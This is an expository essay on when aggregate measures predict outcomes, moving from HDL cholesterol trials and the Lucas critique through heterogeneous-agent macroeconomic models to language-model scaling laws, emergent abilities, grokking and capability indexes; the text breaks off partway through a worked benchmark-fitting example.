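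*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects can't explain all of torcetrapib's failure. If raising HDL were as beneficial as hoped, the side effects would have had to cancel a very large fall in deaths as well as cause the extra ones. The paper's calculation adds percentages and assumes that the full benefit would arrive within the short trial, so the size of the gap between expected and actual deaths is uncertain. Drugs without torcetrapib's side effects provide a better test of whether raising HDL helps.

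#### Later drugs of the same class

| Drug | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +72% | −25% | 25% higher |
| Dalcetrapib | +30% | None | No reduction |
| Evacetrapib | +133% | −31% | No difference |

Dalcetrapib did not raise blood pressure, but its effect on HDL was fairly small. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, 2017) reports the stronger test, which randomly assigned 12,092 patients to evacetrapib or a placebo on top of standard treatment. Earlier studies of evacetrapib had found no sign of torcetrapib's side effects. Over a median of 26 months of treatment, 12.9% of the evacetrapib group and 12.8% of the placebo group had a major cardiovascular event.

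Average HDL in the evacetrapib group rose from about 45 to 106 mg/dL, while average LDL fell from about 81 to 56. Their sum therefore rose by about 35, and the invented formula, 2 × LDL − HDL, fell from 117 to about 6. Neither number predicted the patients' outcomes. The fall in LDL brought no visible benefit, although lowering LDL with statins clearly reduces risk. The trial may have been too short to detect a small effect, since its 95% interval ran from a 9% reduction in the event rate to an 11% increase.

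A fourth drug, anacetrapib, did reduce major coronary events, by 9% in a trial of about 30,000 patients that lasted about four years. The drug roughly doubled HDL, but it also lowered LDL and similar particles, which the investigators thought could account for the benefit. The trial is therefore poor evidence that raising HDL protects the heart.

An HDL cholesterol reading is a total over many particles, which the body makes and clears in several ways. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* collects genetic findings in which the effect on heart disease depends on how HDL changes. A rare variant in the SCARB1 gene raises HDL and increases the risk of heart disease, while common variants that weaken CETP raise HDL and reduce the risk. People with damaged copies of the ABCA1 gene have less HDL but no more heart disease than others. The CETP variants best fit the original hope that raising HDL would protect against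 heart disease, but if they also lower LDL, as CETP-inhibiting drugs do, we cannot tell from them which change is protective.

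## Economic aggregates when people respond to policy

The cholesterol examples assumed that a unit of LDL affects the heart the same way whatever doctors plan to do. Households and firms, however, act partly on what they expect a government or central bank to do. When policy changes, their expectations change too, and this may alter the relations among inflation, employment and spending that economists measured under the old policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after the American economist Robert Lucas.

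### Inflation, unemployment and the Lucas critique

In many historical records, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. By the early 1970s, most of the large statistical models of the American economy implied that a government could get permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) presents a model of output, which generally rises as unemployment falls. In the model's data, output is higher when inflation is higher, but permanently higher inflation does not permanently raise output.

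Each seller in the model sees the price in their own market but not the general price level. A higher price may mean that customers want more of this seller's goods, which is a reason to produce more. It may also mean that all prices are rising, which is not. The seller can't tell the two apart and attributes part of the rise to each, based on experience. Averaged over all markets, this gives

output above normal = θ × β × (inflation − expected inflation)

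Here β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own price has risen relative to others. The fraction θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to their own market:

θ = variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of surprises in the general price level)

Suppose β is 1, the two variances are equal, and inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%. An economist who plots the data will find that output is half a percent higher for each extra point of inflation. In Lucas's simplest version, adding past inflation rates would not improve the fit, so the relation passes the history test.

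Now the government raises average inflation to 6%. The old relation predicts that output will be permanently 2% higher. Output does rise by 2% while people still expect 2% inflation, but the gain disappears once they expect 6%. If the government then returned to 2% inflation while people still expected 6%, output would fall to 2% below normal.

The slope can change too. If the new policy is also more erratic and doubles the typical size of price surprises, their variance quadruples and θ falls from 1/2 to 1/5. Sellers have learned that a higher price usually reflects general inflation, so a one-point surprise now raises output by only 0.2%.

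Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept refitting their equations and shifting them up or down to correct for recent errors, so they could follow a relation as it drifted. But they could not learn from this how a new policy would change the relation. An aggregate relation can therefore be enough to predict the economy under one policy but not enough to control it.

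The resulting errors can be large. In another of Lucas's examples, the government gives firms a tax credit for buying equipment. Standard estimates assumed that firms expected any credit to be permanent, although governments often meant it to be temporary so that firms would buy sooner. Lucas considered a credit that usually lasts one year and follows an average of five years without one, with a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%. He calculated that introducing this credit would raise firms' desired capital about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicted for a credit of the same size, because firms would expect it to end.

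Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of a policy if it followed a stable rule that people understood, because the economist and the public would then be forecasting the same thing. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes an early attempt to make such predictions. It lets expectations respond to policy in two existing models, including one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and simulates different constant rates of money growth.

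A separate question is how much the critique explains the rise in both inflation and unemployment in the 1970s. Lucas pointed out that the fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the start of the inflation but not the unfavourable shift that followed. Keynesian economists who looked for changes in behaviour after policy changes mostly concluded that such changes in behaviour were not the main cause.

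### Goodhart's law

A similar problem arises when people act on the measure itself. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted encyclopedia entry, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls how central banks in the early 1970s began targeting the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had been most stably related to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen. At a conference that year, Goodhart remarked, as a joke based on limited evidence, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

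Suppose a central bank limits the growth of one kind of deposit, and commercial banks respond by offering nearly identical accounts that fall outside the definition. The measured total grows more slowly, but customers have as much money to spend as before. In the Phillips curve example, by contrast, nobody is trying to influence the inflation figure. It still measures inflation correctly after the policy changes, but people respond to inflation differently.

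Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is more general, because the authorities may also change their own behaviour. Once they have set a target, they have a reason to overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) widen the term further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, using it for several distinct ways in which optimizing hard for a metric stops helping or starts to do harm.

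A measure can remain useful even when people manipulate it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest data and then applies it to people who can alter their data at a cost. Suppose a lender's rule adds 2 points to an applicant's score for each unit of some reported figure, and exaggerating by *a* units costs the applicant the equivalent of 2*a*² points. The applicant does best by exaggerating by half a unit, which adds 1 point to the score and costs the equivalent of half a point.

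If every applicant faces the same cost of exaggerating, the lender can subtract 1 point from everyone and recover the honest scores. Applicants still pay that cost, because anyone who reported honestly would end up a point too low. But if some applicants can exaggerate at a quarter of the cost, they will exaggerate by 2 units and gain 4 points. If the lender can't tell which applicants these are, no single correction works for everyone, so hidden differences in the cost of manipulation matter more here than manipulation itself. Hennessy and Goodhart cite earlier work in which such differences prevent a statistician from removing the bias.

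### An economy that one average nearly describes

*Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (Krusell and Smith, 1998) provides the best evidence that, when policy stays the same, an economy's future sometimes depends very little on how wealth is divided among households. Households in the paper's model move in and out of work, cannot insure against losing their jobs, and save by owning capital, such as machines and buildings. The whole economy also alternates between good and bad times.

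To decide how much to save, a household needs to forecast wages and the return on capital, which depend on the total amount of capital. Next quarter's total depends on everyone's saving, so a perfect forecast could require the wealth of every household. Krusell and Smith tried something much simpler:

1. Assume that households forecast mean capital from its present value alone, with one equation for good times and another for bad.
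2. Work out how much each household would save if it believed these equations.
3. Simulate many households over a long period and fit new equations to the resulting mean capital.
4. Repeat until the fitted equations match the assumed ones.

In good times, the result was

log of next quarter's mean capital = 0.095 + 0.962 × log of this quarter's

The equation explained 99.9998% of the variation in next quarter's capital. Part of that fit is due to capital changing slowly, so even a forecast of no change would be close. The forecast errors are more informative, and were typically about 0.003% of capital in good times and slightly larger in bad times.

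Small errors can add up if a forecaster applies the equation many times in a row. An error that always had the same sign would eventually grow to 1 / (1 − 0.962), or about 26 times its size, which here is still less than 0.1% of capital. Den Haan (2008), in *Assessing the accuracy of the aggregate law of motion*, recommends running the equation forward by itself for many periods and comparing its path with the simulated economy's, which is a stricter check than the one-quarter fit.

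Mean capital works so well because most capital belongs to households that save nearly the same share of each extra dollar of wealth. If every household saved exactly the same share, moving a dollar from one to another would leave total saving unchanged, just as moving a vehicle between two uncongested roads leaves total flow unchanged. Preston and Roca (2006) solved a model of this type with formulas instead of simulation and found that a household's saving is almost linear in its own capital. The exceptions are households with almost no wealth, which spend more of each extra dollar but own very little of the capital.

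Suppose these poor households own 0.5% of all capital and keep 80 cents of an extra dollar until the next quarter, while everyone else keeps 98 cents. If a tenth of the poor households' capital moved to richer households, total capital in the next quarter would rise by 0.05% × 0.18, or about 0.009%. The effect is small because so little capital moves, even though the saving rates differ a good deal.

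### When spending depends on who has cash

The rich own most capital, but spending is spread much more widely. *Monetary Policy According to HANK* (Kaplan, Moll and Violante, 2018) studies how spending responds when a central bank cuts interest rates. HANK stands for "heterogeneous agent New Keynesian". New Keynesian models, in which prices adjust slowly, are the standard tool for analysing monetary policy, and most earlier ones had a single representative household.

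Households in the HANK model hold two kinds of assets. Liquid assets, such as bank deposits, are easy to spend but earn little. Illiquid assets, such as housing and retirement savings, earn more but cost money to buy or sell. About 30% of households in the model have almost no liquid assets, as in American survey data. Roughly two thirds of these households have illiquid wealth, so a household can be fairly well off and still have to cut its spending when its pay falls.

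#### Direct and indirect effects

Kaplan and colleagues divide the effect of a rate cut into two parts. The direct effect is how much spending would change if household income stayed the same. It arises mainly because saving becomes less attractive. The indirect effect comes from the higher wages and government payments that follow when spending rises.

With a single household, no government debt and a rate cut that fades at rate η, the direct share has a simple formula:

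direct share = η / (ρ + η)

Here ρ is the rate at which the household discounts the future, which in this model is also the fraction of any extra income it spends each quarter. With ρ at 0.5% and η at 50% per quarter, the direct share is 0.5 / 0.505, or 99%. The indirect effect is tiny because the household saves nearly all of any temporary income.

The table compares models with increasing household detail. In the spender–saver models, 30% of households spend all their income as it arrives and the others plan ahead.

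| Model | Rise in consumption per one-point cut in the quarterly interest rate | Direct share |
|---|---|---|
| One household, no government debt or capital | 2.0% | 99% |
| One household, with debt and capital | 2.1% | 94% |
| Spenders and savers, no debt or capital | 2.0% | 69% |
| Spenders and savers, with debt and capital | 2.8% | 50% |
| HANK, with a full distribution of households | 2.9% | 19% |

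The total response is the same in the first and third rows, but its causes differ. Spenders ignore the interest rate, which weakens the direct effect by 30%, but they also spend all the extra income that others' spending creates, which exactly offsets the loss. An economist with data only on total consumption and interest rates could not determine which of the two models was right.

In HANK, higher wages account for 51% of the response and higher government payments for 32%, while changes in the return on illiquid assets and in share prices subtract about 2%. The direct share is far below the 70% expected if the only difference were that 30% of households ignored interest rates. Households with modest savings also respond weakly, because they don't plan far ahead when they may run out of cash later. A lower rate also reduces savers' interest income and leads some households to move money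 into illiquid assets instead of spending it.

A rate cut lowers the interest the government pays on its debt. In the main version of HANK, the government immediately passes this saving on to households. If it instead mostly uses the saving to reduce its debt for the time being, consumption rises by 1.7% instead of 2.9%. In the single-household model, the timing makes no difference, because the household saves any payment it will later have to repay in taxes. A rate cut in HANK is therefore an ambiguous manipulation unless the central bank knows what the government will do. Kaplan and colleagues knew of no evidence on which response is most likely in practice.

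#### The same transfer to different people

An average is not enough to predict the effect of giving people money. Suppose 300 of 1,000 households have no cash on hand and spend 40% of a $500 payment within three months, while the other 700 spend 6%. The average is about 16%, the same as for a $500 payment in HANK. The government has $150,000, enough to pay 300 households.

| Who receives $500 | Rise in mean income | Extra spending within three months |
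|---|---|---|
| The 300 households without cash | $150 | $60,000 |
| 300 households chosen at random | $150 | about $24,300 |
| 300 households with cash | $150 | $9,000 |

The total payment and the average response are enough to forecast spending when the government chooses recipients at random, but the forecast would be far off if payments went only to one group. Income or total wealth would be a poor way to identify households without cash, since many of them own homes or have retirement savings.

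### Where the two results conflict

Krusell and Smith's findings are mostly compatible with those of Kaplan and colleagues because the two sets of findings concern different outcomes. In HANK, households with almost no liquid assets hold 2.5% of all wealth but account for 20% of consumption (4.4% and 25% in American surveys). If these households lost a tenth of their wealth, total wealth would fall by 0.25%, whereas cutting their spending by a tenth would reduce total consumption by 2%.

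The two do conflict if someone concludes from Krusell and Smith's result that a single average household can stand in for the population. An extended version of their model gives a reason not to. Households in it differ in patience, which makes wealth about as unequal as in the United States. Mean capital still predicts its own next value very well, but total consumption no longer behaves like that of a single household that plans far ahead and ignores temporary changes in income.

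Krusell and Smith's equation is also open to the Lucas critique, because it describes mean capital under the policies built into their simulation. A new programme that regularly moved wealth between households, or that made people worry less about losing their jobs, could change how much households save and therefore change the equation's coefficients. An economist would have to solve the households' decisions again to predict the effect.

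A single-household model is nearly good enough for some policy questions. Kaplan and colleagues found that a given rise in output came with similar inflation in HANK and in the comparable single-household model, because firms set prices the same way in both. However, the same rate cut raised output and inflation more in HANK.

### How much detail economic models now carry

Economists can now use descriptions that fall between one average and a full list of households. Reiter (2009), in *Approximate and Almost-Exact Aggregation in Dynamic Stochastic Heterogeneous-Agent Models*, uses methods from control theory to find a shorter description that reproduces a detailed model with high precision. His approximations keep 50 or more variables, many more than Krusell and Smith's single mean but few enough for a computer to handle easily. HANK tracks the joint distribution of liquid assets, illiquid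 assets and earning ability.

Less detail can be enough if the question is narrow. Kaplan and colleagues also tried a version of their model with only liquid assets. With a suitable discount rate, it nearly matched the full model on the average response to a $500 payment and on the direct and total effects of a rate cut. But it contained only about a twelfth as much wealth. It also left out capital, so it could not show how investment and share prices affect household income after a rate cut.

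More detail has not clearly led to better forecasts. *Estimating HANK for Central Banks* (Acharya, Chen and colleagues, 2023), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the forecasts of a prominent HANK model and a well-known single-household model from 2007 on data not used to fit either one. The HANK model was notably less accurate for measures of real economic activity. Its consumption forecasts were especially disappointing because it describes household spending in more detail. The study compared only two models, and a better HANK model might forecast more accurately. But the result fits Lucas's view that a model can forecast well without being a good guide to policy, and it suggests that a model may also be a good guide to policy without forecasting well.

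The main reason to model household detail is therefore policy analysis, such as predicting who will spend a payment or how the effect of a rate cut depends on the government's budget. But these predictions depend on quantities that economists have not measured well. Kaplan and colleagues call for better evidence on what it costs households to move money between liquid and illiquid assets, and on how they do so after a shock. If a new policy or a new kind of loan made it much easier to borrow against a house, fewer households would be short of cash, and a model fitted to earlier data would overstate how much households spend when their income rises.

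## What a smooth training curve shows about a model's abilities

Like mean capital in Krusell and Smith's economy, the training loss of a language model is an average that people can often forecast very accurately. A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and 1/100 gives 4.6.

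Training loss is the mean of these losses over a very large number of tokens from many kinds of text. Developers usually judge a model by its loss on text held back from training, so that memorizing training passages doesn't lower the result. They sometimes report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. They call the first, general stage of training pretraining.

### Forecasting the loss of a larger model

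A scaling law relates loss to the resources that go into training. With C for the amount of computing, it usually has the form

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

The floor is the loss that remains no matter how much computing power the developer adds. If α is 0.15, ten times as much computing power removes 29% of the loss above the floor, and a hundred times as much removes half.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used version, which separates the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) from the number of training tokens D:

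loss = floor + A / N^a + B / D^b

Training compute, C, is proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase N only by reducing D. At the best split, the last two terms stay in a fixed ratio, and both shrink as C^(−ab/(a + b)). If a and b are both 0.3, compute has the exponent of 0.15 used in the example above.

Developers fit a curve to the losses of small training runs and extend it to predict the loss of a larger one. The Marin team tested this method with a forecast registered in advance. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026), the description of one model in the series, the team predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using 300 times less computing than the run itself. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast, to within 0.66%, the losses of five particle physics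 models that used up to 113 times as much computing as any run in the fit.

These percentages make the forecasts look slightly better than they are, because the loss includes the floor. If the floor made up three quarters of the loss, a 0.2% error in the total would be a 0.8% error in the part that training can change, which would still be a very good forecast.

But a scaling law describes well-tuned models, and tuning takes work. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many settings they tried for quantities such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. With 4 settings per model size, they could see no law. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and an accurate one took 256. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of randomly chosen settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at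 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

The forecast also becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the small runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) warns that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve. The law may then need refitting, as Lucas's economic relations may when policy changes.

### How abrupt steps can add up to a smooth curve

A smooth curve for the mean does not imply that the model's abilities improve smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model learns separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. The mean loss then follows a power law for these reasons:

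1. Rank the skills by how often text calls for them, and suppose that the share of tokens that depend on skill k is proportional to k^(−(α + 1)).
2. On those tokens, the loss is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards.
3. The model learns the most common skills first. Once it has n of them, its mean loss is a, plus (b − a) times the share of tokens that depend on a skill it still lacks.
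4. Adding up k^(−(α + 1)) over all the skills beyond n gives approximately n^(−α) / α, so the loss above the floor is proportional to n^(−α).
5. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α).

Suppose α is 1. After 10 skills, about 5.8% of tokens still depend on something the model hasn't learned, and after 100 skills about 0.6% do. The next skill matters for only 0.006% of tokens. Learning it removes about 1% of the remaining loss above the floor, which would be hard to see on a graph. But on those tokens, the loss drops from b to a all at once. As with the repeated attempts discussed earlier, the power law comes from combining parts that don't individually follow one.

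The same reasoning gives an exponent for data. If the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, rarer skills need more text, and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α + 1)). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this idea to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. Training on the same text again doesn't add examples of new rare skills.

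#### Evidence for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first built a task that fits their assumptions. Each input named one of 500 subtasks and included a string of 100 bits. The network had to decide whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even, with a different three for each subtask. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the mean loss fell smoothly along a power law. The experiment shows that many sudden gains can produce a smooth loss curve, but not that language models learn this way.

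Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia language models on about 10 million tokens. The mean loss of the six smallest followed a power law in the number of parameters with an exponent of 0.083, which means that halving the loss would take more than 4,000 times as many parameters. The largest model did not fit the trend. On some individual tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this is because predicting most tokens takes several skills, though the losses would look much the same if learning were gradual.

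They also tried to count the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which of the smallest model's parameters mattered for predicting them. If the theory is right, group size should fall as a power of rank, with an exponent of −1.08. They found −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which agrees with the prediction. But the test is weak, because the result would also agree with values of α from 0.04 to 0.44.

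Later work has found more cases of abrupt learning under a smooth mean. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had hidden. But other mechanisms could produce a smooth curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model, in which learning one skill lets the next begin. The domino model predicts the same exponent for training steps as for parameters, while the quantization model predicts a smaller exponent for steps. Published results seem to fit the domino model's prediction better.

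A third explanation for a smooth curve doesn't involve missing skills. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, researchers at MIT found that language models store all their tokens at once as overlapping patterns. The overlaps cause errors, which shrink steadily as the model gets wider, almost regardless of how often different concepts appear. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the total loss curve whether the parts that make it up change abruptly.

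### Steady change inside a model before a sudden jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied abrupt learning by training a small network to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, or epochs, its test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

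Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number at an angle on a circle and combines the two angles, much as one adds hours on a clock. It scores each possible answer c using

cos(2πk × (a + b − c) / 113)

which is highest when c is the right answer. With k equal to 1, the answer next to the right one would score almost as high. The network uses five values of k at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

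The five values, called key frequencies, provided a way to look back at earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues followed four quantities:

- Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies in the network's output. It measures how well the circular method works by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove the key frequencies. It rises as the network relies less on memorized answers and more on the circular method.
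- The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, measures how far the network's weights are concentrated in a few frequencies.
- The sum of squared weights measures the overall size of the network's parameters. Their training method included weight decay, which constantly pushes parameters towards zero.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Other changes |
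|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls | Gini coefficient roughly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises | Squared weights fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Squared weights fall sharply, Gini coefficient rises sharply |

The network built its general method during the long flat period. The jump came later, when weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with that method. Training and test loss fail the matched-aggregate test because a network at 2,000 epochs and one at 9,000 have about the same losses, but only the second is close to solving the task.

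Nobody could have calculated the restricted or excluded loss during the first training run, because both require the key frequencies of the finished network. Calculating the Gini coefficient doesn't require the exact frequencies, but an analyst would have to know that the network uses waves. An analyst could calculate the sum of squared weights without knowing this, but that sum alone would not have shown what the network was learning. Even with all four measures, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

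Their case is also unusually simple, with one task and one mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, still describes grokking as the setting with the most complete demonstration of such measures. Researchers still typically derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

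In the early 2020s, several studies reported that large language models had "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly at some size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

Suppose a problem has ten independent steps and a model has the same chance of getting each one right. If a test gives credit only when all ten are right, the model's score is that chance raised to the tenth power.

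| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 problems, a model that gets each step right half the time has about a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero.

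Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems. Accuracy on longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell gradually. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the jumps other researchers had identified in a large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

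The average per step isn't enough to predict the final score either, because the steps may not be independent. A model that gets all ten steps right on half the problems and all ten wrong on the others also averages 50% per step, but it solves half the problems instead of one in a thousand.

#### Jumps that remain

Critics replied that some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists examples such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. It also objects to a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total gain by the typical gain from one model to the next. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 8.5, which is below the threshold for a jump, although most people would call the last step sudden.

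*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at many stages of training. Accuracy began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and the same was true of two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same kind of network on addition from different random starting points and tested it on longer numbers. The results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. If larger models simply had a better chance of landing in the successful cluster, the average over many runs could improve smoothly with size, but a forecast for a single run could give only the odds of success.

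All-or-nothing scoring can therefore create apparent jumps, but it doesn't explain all of them. And someone who needs a correct total from a calculation still cares about the last column of the table, even if the middle column rises smoothly.

Forecasters have built a method on the original criticism. In the Marin series, the smaller models' accuracy stays close to chance while the probabilities they assign to the answers improve smoothly. The team therefore forecasts the probabilities, then converts them to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, 2026) predicts accuracy directly from the training budget, for budgets up to 6.7 times as large as those used for fitting.

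### When loss predicts a particular ability

If loss were sufficient for prediction, two models with the same loss would have the same abilities. Some recent experiments come close to this result. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared Llama and Mamba models, which have very different designs, and found that they performed almost equally well when trained on the same data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained some models on repeated text and others on paraphrases. All the results lay on one curve relating loss to performance on later tests, and the study concludes that loss is a sufficient statistic for ability across those settings.

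The relationship between loss and performance is less reliable for individual tasks and when the data vary. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On other tasks, performance worsened, rose and then dropped, jumped, or showed no clear trend as loss fell. The count refers to one family of curves, so other methods may be able to predict performance on some of the remaining tasks.

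Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison between models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models were better at answering a series of connected questions about a passage when the models had the same loss on C4, but the C4 models were better when they had the same loss on computer code.

Even when models are trained on the same data, a lower loss doesn't always mean better performance. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) trained a wide 64-layer model and a narrow 256-layer one on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower loss but did slightly worse on the tests. *Nexus* (2026) introduces a training method that leaves pretraining loss almost unchanged but improves later performance. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models with similar losses sometimes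 performed differently after further training on reasoning problems, and the weight decay that gave the lowest loss was not always best for those problems.

Lowering the loss, like lowering total cholesterol, can have different effects depending on how it is done. Adding compute to a fixed training recipe may predictably improve a given ability, but reaching the same loss by changing the model's shape may not.

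More detail about the loss can improve a forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a model's losses on individual tokens and its past accuracy to predict its future accuracy on 66 tasks. The average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve based on mean loss. The method also allowed curves of any shape, so the token losses may account for only part of the gain.

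#### Training after pretraining

The largest differences between models with equal loss come from later stages of training. After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as solving problems or writing working code. This can greatly improve the model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using pretraining loss as a common measure of progress that could inform safety standards. On OpenAI's own test text, the loss had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then to below 0.8. Pachocki argued that loss remains informative after models outgrow each generation of benchmarks, but he also wrote that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss.

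Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with figures for both companies' models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives these for OpenAI's, with a capability index that combines benchmark scores:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
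| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved a great deal.

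Loss is even less adequate for control. A legal limit on pretraining loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also expects that developers under such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning and could manipulate the measure. Losses would also be hard to compare across companies, because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including benchmarks that measure what a model can do after all its training.

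## Single-number indexes of AI capability

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, so people who compare finished models mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability index combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in November 2026 with a score of 65 on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

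### Averages and fitted abilities

The simplest index is the average of a model's benchmark scores. This works well if every model is tested on every benchmark, but few are. Testers often skip old benchmarks for strong models, which would get nearly full marks, and new benchmarks for weak models, which would score close to zero. The average then depends partly on which benchmarks each model was tested on.

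Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid this problem by fitting an ability number C to each model, and a difficulty D and slope α to each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

Suppose three models have taken some of three benchmarks. All the slopes are 1, and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

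| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average of available scores | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88% | 50% | – | 69% | 2 |
| Q | – | 73% | 27% | 50% | 3 |
| R | 95% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 3 |

The first two models are enough to place everything on one scale:

1. P's 88% on the easy benchmark requires C − D to be 2, so P's ability is 2.
2. P scores 50% on the medium benchmark, so its difficulty is also 2.
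3. Q's 73% on the medium benchmark puts Q's ability 1 above that, at 3.
4. Q's 27% on the hard benchmark puts its difficulty 1 above Q's ability, at 4.

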